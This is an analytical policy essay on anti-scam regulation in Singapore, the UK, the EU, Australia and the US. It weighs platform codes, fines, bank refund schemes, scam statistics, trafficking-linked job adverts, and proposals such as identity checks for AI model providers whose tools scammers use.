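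Goh (2026), Singapore's minister of state for home affairs, told Parliament in *Second Reading of the Scams (Countermeasures) and Other Matters Bill* that officials had issued over 70,000 orders to block websites in 2026 and received only six requests to reconsider one. The low number of requests is weak evidence that the orders were accurate, because scammers have little reason to appeal and an honest business abroad might not notice that Singapore had blocked its site. Accuracy will matter more under the new law, which allows a computer program to issue orders. Goh promised audits of blocked sites, and the error rate they find would be more informative than the number of appeals.

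Singapore's police issued three stricter codes in August 2026, and platforms must meet most of the requirements by January 31, 2027. Under the Singapore Police Force's *Code of Practice for Online Messaging and Conferencing Services* (2026), services such as WhatsApp and Telegram must get users' consent before a stranger adds them to a group, and show details such as an unknown account's age and the country linked to it. Someone offered a job by a recruiter claiming to be in London could see that the account was a week old and linked to another country. Services must also check advertisers against government records and review adverts before people in Singapore see them. Facebook, Instagram and TikTok have similar advertising duties, according to the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia's summary, *SPF Issues New and Enhanced Codes of Practice* (2026).

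Singapore's Parliament raised the maximum fine from S$1 million to S$10 million (about US$7.8 million) on September 9, 2026 (Sun, 2026, *Online account mules face jail under new anti-scam laws*). The police office will be able to impose the fine without going to court. A company can appeal only to the home affairs minister, who also oversees the police. According to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada, rights groups had earlier called for the Act's repeal because they feared the government could use it against dissenters.

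It is unclear whether the maximum fine of S$10 million is enough to deter a company like Meta, which earns about US$7 billion a year from its riskiest scam adverts, according to its internal documents. If one percent of that came from Singapore, it would take nine maximum fines a year to cancel it out. Goh said that each failure to achieve a required outcome may count separately, so repeated fines are possible.

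### Whether scams fell in Singapore

The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) shows a broad fall in reported scams.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scam cases | 19,644 | 16,821 | −14% |
| All losses | S$500.2 million | S$410.6 million | −18% |
| Cases that began with a phone call | 3,206 | 1,631 | −49% |
| Job scam cases | 2,717 | 2,247 | −17% |
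| Job scam losses | S$64.0 million | S$34.9 million | −45% |

The new fines and the August codes came too late to explain any of this. Police credit earlier measures, including directives to Apple, Google and Meta against impersonation scams, limits on scam mules' access to banking and phone services, and wider disruption of scam websites. The original codes, in force since June 2024, may also have helped.

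The two directives to Meta are the clearest test because they applied to only one of its platforms, Facebook. In September 2025, police ordered Meta to act against Facebook adverts and accounts that impersonated senior government figures. Fewer scams on Facebook impersonated those people afterward, but scammers switched to impersonating others, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Issuance of Implementation Directive to Meta Under the Online Criminal Harms Act* (2026). A second directive in January 2026 covered more people. Cases in which scammers contacted people through Facebook fell by 36 percent in the first half of 2026, compared with 10 percent on Instagram, which Meta also owns. This is decent evidence that the directives worked, although Meta may also have made other changes to Facebook.

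Alongside the police's claim of success, Sun reports that scams impersonating government officials fell from 1,772 to 1,363. This is less convincing evidence about Facebook, because these scammers mostly used phone calls and WhatsApp.

There is less evidence that the codes worked. Cases on the services they cover fell by 14.1 percent, about the same as the 14.4 percent fall in all scam cases. More than half of the overall fall was in phone call scams, which the codes don't cover. On Carousell, an online marketplace that has had its own code since 2024, cases rose by 17 percent, partly because of a rise in frauds involving Pokémon cards.

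The large fall in job scam losses is encouraging, but nobody has isolated its cause. The average loss dropped from about S$23,600 to S$15,500. Cryptocurrency losses across all scams fell by 43 percent, which police think may reflect their new tracing team and public warnings. Singapore also began caning some scam offenders at the end of 2025. Scammers may also have turned to other countries, where losses would not appear in Singapore's figures.

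The January 2027 deadline allows a better test. Researchers could compare monthly cases on Facebook in Singapore with those in Malaysia, where the same codes will not apply to Facebook. If cases fell sharply in Singapore but stayed level in Malaysia, the codes would be the most likely explanation. If cases rose in Malaysia, scammers might have moved there.

### Who pays when the target sends the money

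Singapore also expects banks, payment firms and mobile operators that breach set duties to prevent phishing to compensate their customers, under guidelines in force since December 16, 2024 (Allen & Gledhill, 2024). For example, a bank must block transfers that rapidly drain a large balance, or hold them for at least 24 hours.

The guidelines do not cover payments that the target chose to make. Finextra's *Banks and telcos to be held jointly responsible for phishing scams*, which reproduces the official announcement, lists job scams among the exclusions. Dana, the invented applicant who paid $1,400 to release her earnings, would receive no compensation under the guidelines. Nor would most people who lose money to scams in Singapore, since 81 percent of cases reported in the first half of 2026 involved transfers the target made.

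Since October 7, 2024, banks in the United Kingdom have had to refund people tricked into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving banks each paying half. There is an exception for customers who were grossly negligent. A task-scam applicant who paid into a money mule's British account could get the money back. The rule doesn't cover someone who bought cryptocurrency through an account in their own name and then sent it to the scammer, because the bank transfer went to their own account. The Wrong Number scammers told at least one target to pay in cryptocurrency.

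Refunds help victims but don't necessarily reduce fraud. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, counted £257.5 million in losses to scams of this kind in the first half of 2025, 12 percent more than a year earlier, although the number of cases fell by 8 percent. Banks may have stopped many small scams while missing large ones, or scammers may have concentrated on richer targets. The refund rule could also have made people more willing to report losses. The figures don't show which of these happened.

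#### The argument over incentives

The case for making companies pay for scam losses is that they can prevent them more cheaply than customers can, but won't spend enough on prevention while somebody else bears the cost. A bank that has to refund scammed customers has a reason to question unusual payments. Unlike a fixed fine, refunds also grow with the harm, and they don't depend on a regulator noticing each failure.

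The main practical objection is that banks struggle to tell a payment made under deception from an ordinary one. Gan (2026) says in *Written Reply To Singapore Parliamentary Questions On The Shared Responsibility Framework* that many payments banks flag turn out to be legitimate. Holding them for a day could make someone lose a flat they are buying or leave a supplier unpaid. The Singapore government also worries that people would take less care if they expected a refund. This objection seems weak for people who lose their life savings to someone they love, since they don't believe they are taking a risk. It is stronger for small payments and false claims.

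The schemes in Singapore and Britain both leave out the platforms where many scams start. When respondents asked Singapore to include them, regulators replied that most such schemes cover only banks and that the government had other powers over platforms, according to The Straits Times' *Banks to have real-time fraud detection from mid-2025*. But a bank sees only the end of a scam, and making it pay for a fraud that began with a Facebook advert doesn't change Meta's incentives.

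Under the European Union's planned payment rules, which negotiators agreed on in November 2025, a platform that knew about fraudulent content and failed to remove it could have to repay a bank that refunded the customer. This would give platforms a reason to act on reports, but little reason to look for scams nobody has reported. The refunds would mainly cover customers deceived by fraudsters posing as their own bank, so they would not help a job applicant caught in a task scam.

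### Platform duties elsewhere

The table compares the main laws governing platforms.

| Law | What platforms must do | Maximum penalty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore: Online Criminal Harms Act | Designated services must prevent scams | S$10 million for each failure | First codes June 2024, stricter ones January 2027 |
| Australia: Scams Prevention Framework | Prevent, detect, report and disrupt scams | A$50 million | Passed February 2025; applies once the government designates an industry |
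| UK: Online Safety Act | Assess and reduce illegal content | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | March 2025 |
| EU: Digital Services Act | Act on reports of illegal content; the largest platforms must also reduce wider risks | 6% of worldwide turnover | August 2023 for the largest platforms, February 2024 for others |

Australia's law covers banks, phone companies and digital platforms together, according to *Singapore’s Shared Responsibility Framework*, a comparison by the anti-scam industry group GASA. The law's effect can't be judged from the date it passed, because at the end of 2025 the government was still consulting on which services to designate under it.

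The British and European penalties increase with a company's size, so they should worry Meta much more than a fixed fine. Early enforcement mostly concerned matters other than scams. Ofcom, the British regulator, fined the message board 4chan £20,000 in October 2025 for ignoring requests for information, before a separate British duty on fraudulent paid adverts had taken effect. The EU fined X €120 million that December, in part because anyone could buy its "verified" badge without a meaningful identity check, which exposed users to impersonation.

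The United States has no comparable federal duty to prevent scams. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects platforms from lawsuits over what other people post, including adverts. Federal payment rules protect customers against transfers they didn't authorise, but usually not against transfers a scammer persuaded them to make. The companies that closed accounts for the Strike Force did so voluntarily.

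Section 230 doesn't block every claim. In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court let people who lost money through fraudulent Facebook adverts pursue a claim that Meta had broken its promise to combat such adverts. A company could avoid this kind of liability by promising less, so these claims are a poor substitute for a legal duty.

### Adverts that lead to a compound

A task scam fits these laws fairly easily because its purpose is to take the applicant's money, but an advert for a customer service job in Bangkok that lures the applicant to KK Park may never ask for a payment.

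Singapore's messaging code covers scams and malicious cyber activity. A recruiter who lies to get someone to fly abroad might be committing the offence of cheating, but the code was evidently written to address financial fraud. Its examples of suspicious advertising include unrealistic promises of financial returns and impersonation of businesses, but not offers of work abroad. LinkedIn is not a designated service, so officials could order it to remove a particular listing, but the codes do not require it to look for others.

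Britain's law is clearer because it lists human trafficking as well as fraud among the offences that platforms must actively address. The EU's law covers anything illegal under European or national law, which includes recruitment for trafficking, and it places extra duties on large platforms, including LinkedIn. Australia's law defines a scam as a deceptive attempt to engage a consumer that would cause loss or harm, and harm surely includes captivity.

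These laws mainly protect people in the countries that passed them, but many compound workers come from elsewhere, including Kenya and Bangladesh. Ofcom has no duty to protect a Bangladeshi engineer looking at a Bangladeshi job group. Stricter rules in rich countries could make things worse for him, because Meta's systems showed some adverts more often elsewhere when they were blocked in Taiwan and Singapore.

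The Stimson Center argues that the main problem is weak enforcement rather than missing laws. That is convincing for trafficking, which every ASEAN country has made a crime, but less so for job adverts. The Center notes that governments and job boards don't consistently check employers against lists of known frauds. Requiring those checks in Kenya or Bangladesh would probably protect more recruits than another duty on companies in Singapore, though it wouldn't help people recruited by a friend.

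### Model providers and resellers

Goh says Singapore's codes apply whether or not a scam uses AI. The codes cover the scam messages that reach a target, but not the company whose model wrote them. Google must follow the messaging code for Google Messages and Google Meet, but not for Gemini. The new law also makes it a crime to sell a WhatsApp account to a scammer, with up to three years in prison for a first offence. This doesn't apply to ChatGPT accounts because ChatGPT isn't a designated service. Another new power lets police order service providers to disable accounts they suspect of involvement in scams, and it may extend to model providers. Goh mentioned banks, phone companies and online services when describing this power, but not AI models.

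The British and European platform laws fit model providers poorly for a similar reason. They mainly concern illegal content that people encounter online, but when a worker in Myanmar asks a model for a translation, only the worker sees the answer.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause significant harm, which can be financial, according to an explanatory note. But Di Girolamo, the C4ADS analyst who examined KT and 007TG, thinks the ban does not explicitly cover the tools scammers use. A dating app whose AI personas manipulate users into paying is closer to what Article 5 describes than a translation program is. Even for such an app, the ban would apply most directly to the scammers, who are already breaking the law.

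Di Girolamo notes that the United States and Britain prosecute AI-enabled crime under existing fraud and cybercrime laws, which leaves the toolmaker's liability unclear. The AI Fraud Deterrence Act, a US House bill introduced in November 2025, would raise penalties for people who use AI to commit fraud. It wouldn't settle whether a vendor like KT is liable, and longer sentences would do little to deter a boss in Myanmar whom American police can't arrest. China's public security ministry has proposed a law that addresses the problem more directly by targeting companies that supply cybercriminals with infrastructure.

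#### Identity checks for API customers

C4ADS proposes that model providers verify customers' identities before giving them API access. A basic check would have exposed KT, one of the two vendors C4ADS investigated, because it was missing from Singapore's company register. But HiSeven, the registered marketing company probably behind the other vendor, 007TG, would have passed.

Vendors could also borrow or buy someone else's identity, as scammers already do with verified LinkedIn profiles and Meta advertising accounts. Identity checks would still raise vendors' costs and give police a name to start from. They would not affect models that a vendor downloads and runs itself.

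Identity checks would also harm lawful users. A provider that collects passports creates a store of documents that hackers can steal and governments can demand, which is a serious risk for journalists and dissidents who depend on anonymity. Developers without the right papers, or from countries whose documents a provider doesn't accept, could lose access entirely. Since 2025, OpenAI has required government ID from organisations seeking access to some of its advanced models, so at least one provider already accepts these drawbacks in some cases.

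Checking only large customers would reduce the harm. A vendor serving one compound of 300 workers, each sending 1,000 messages a day, would make about 300,000 requests a day, far more than most individual developers need. If checks began at 10,000 requests a day, the vendor would need more than 30 accounts to avoid them. The reseller networks Anthropic found already rotate large numbers of accounts, so providers would also need to link accounts that behave alike.

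C4ADS also suggests that translation companies monitor the volume and origin of requests, which might have caught HiSeven after it passed an identity check. If a marketing company suddenly began sending romantic small talk in 20 languages from a town on the Thai border, the translation provider would have good reason to ask who the company's customers are. A law could then make the provider liable if it received a credible warning and did nothing, much as the EU plans to do with platforms. Providers would not be liable for every harmless-looking translation, but the law would depend on someone outside the company finding the scammers first.
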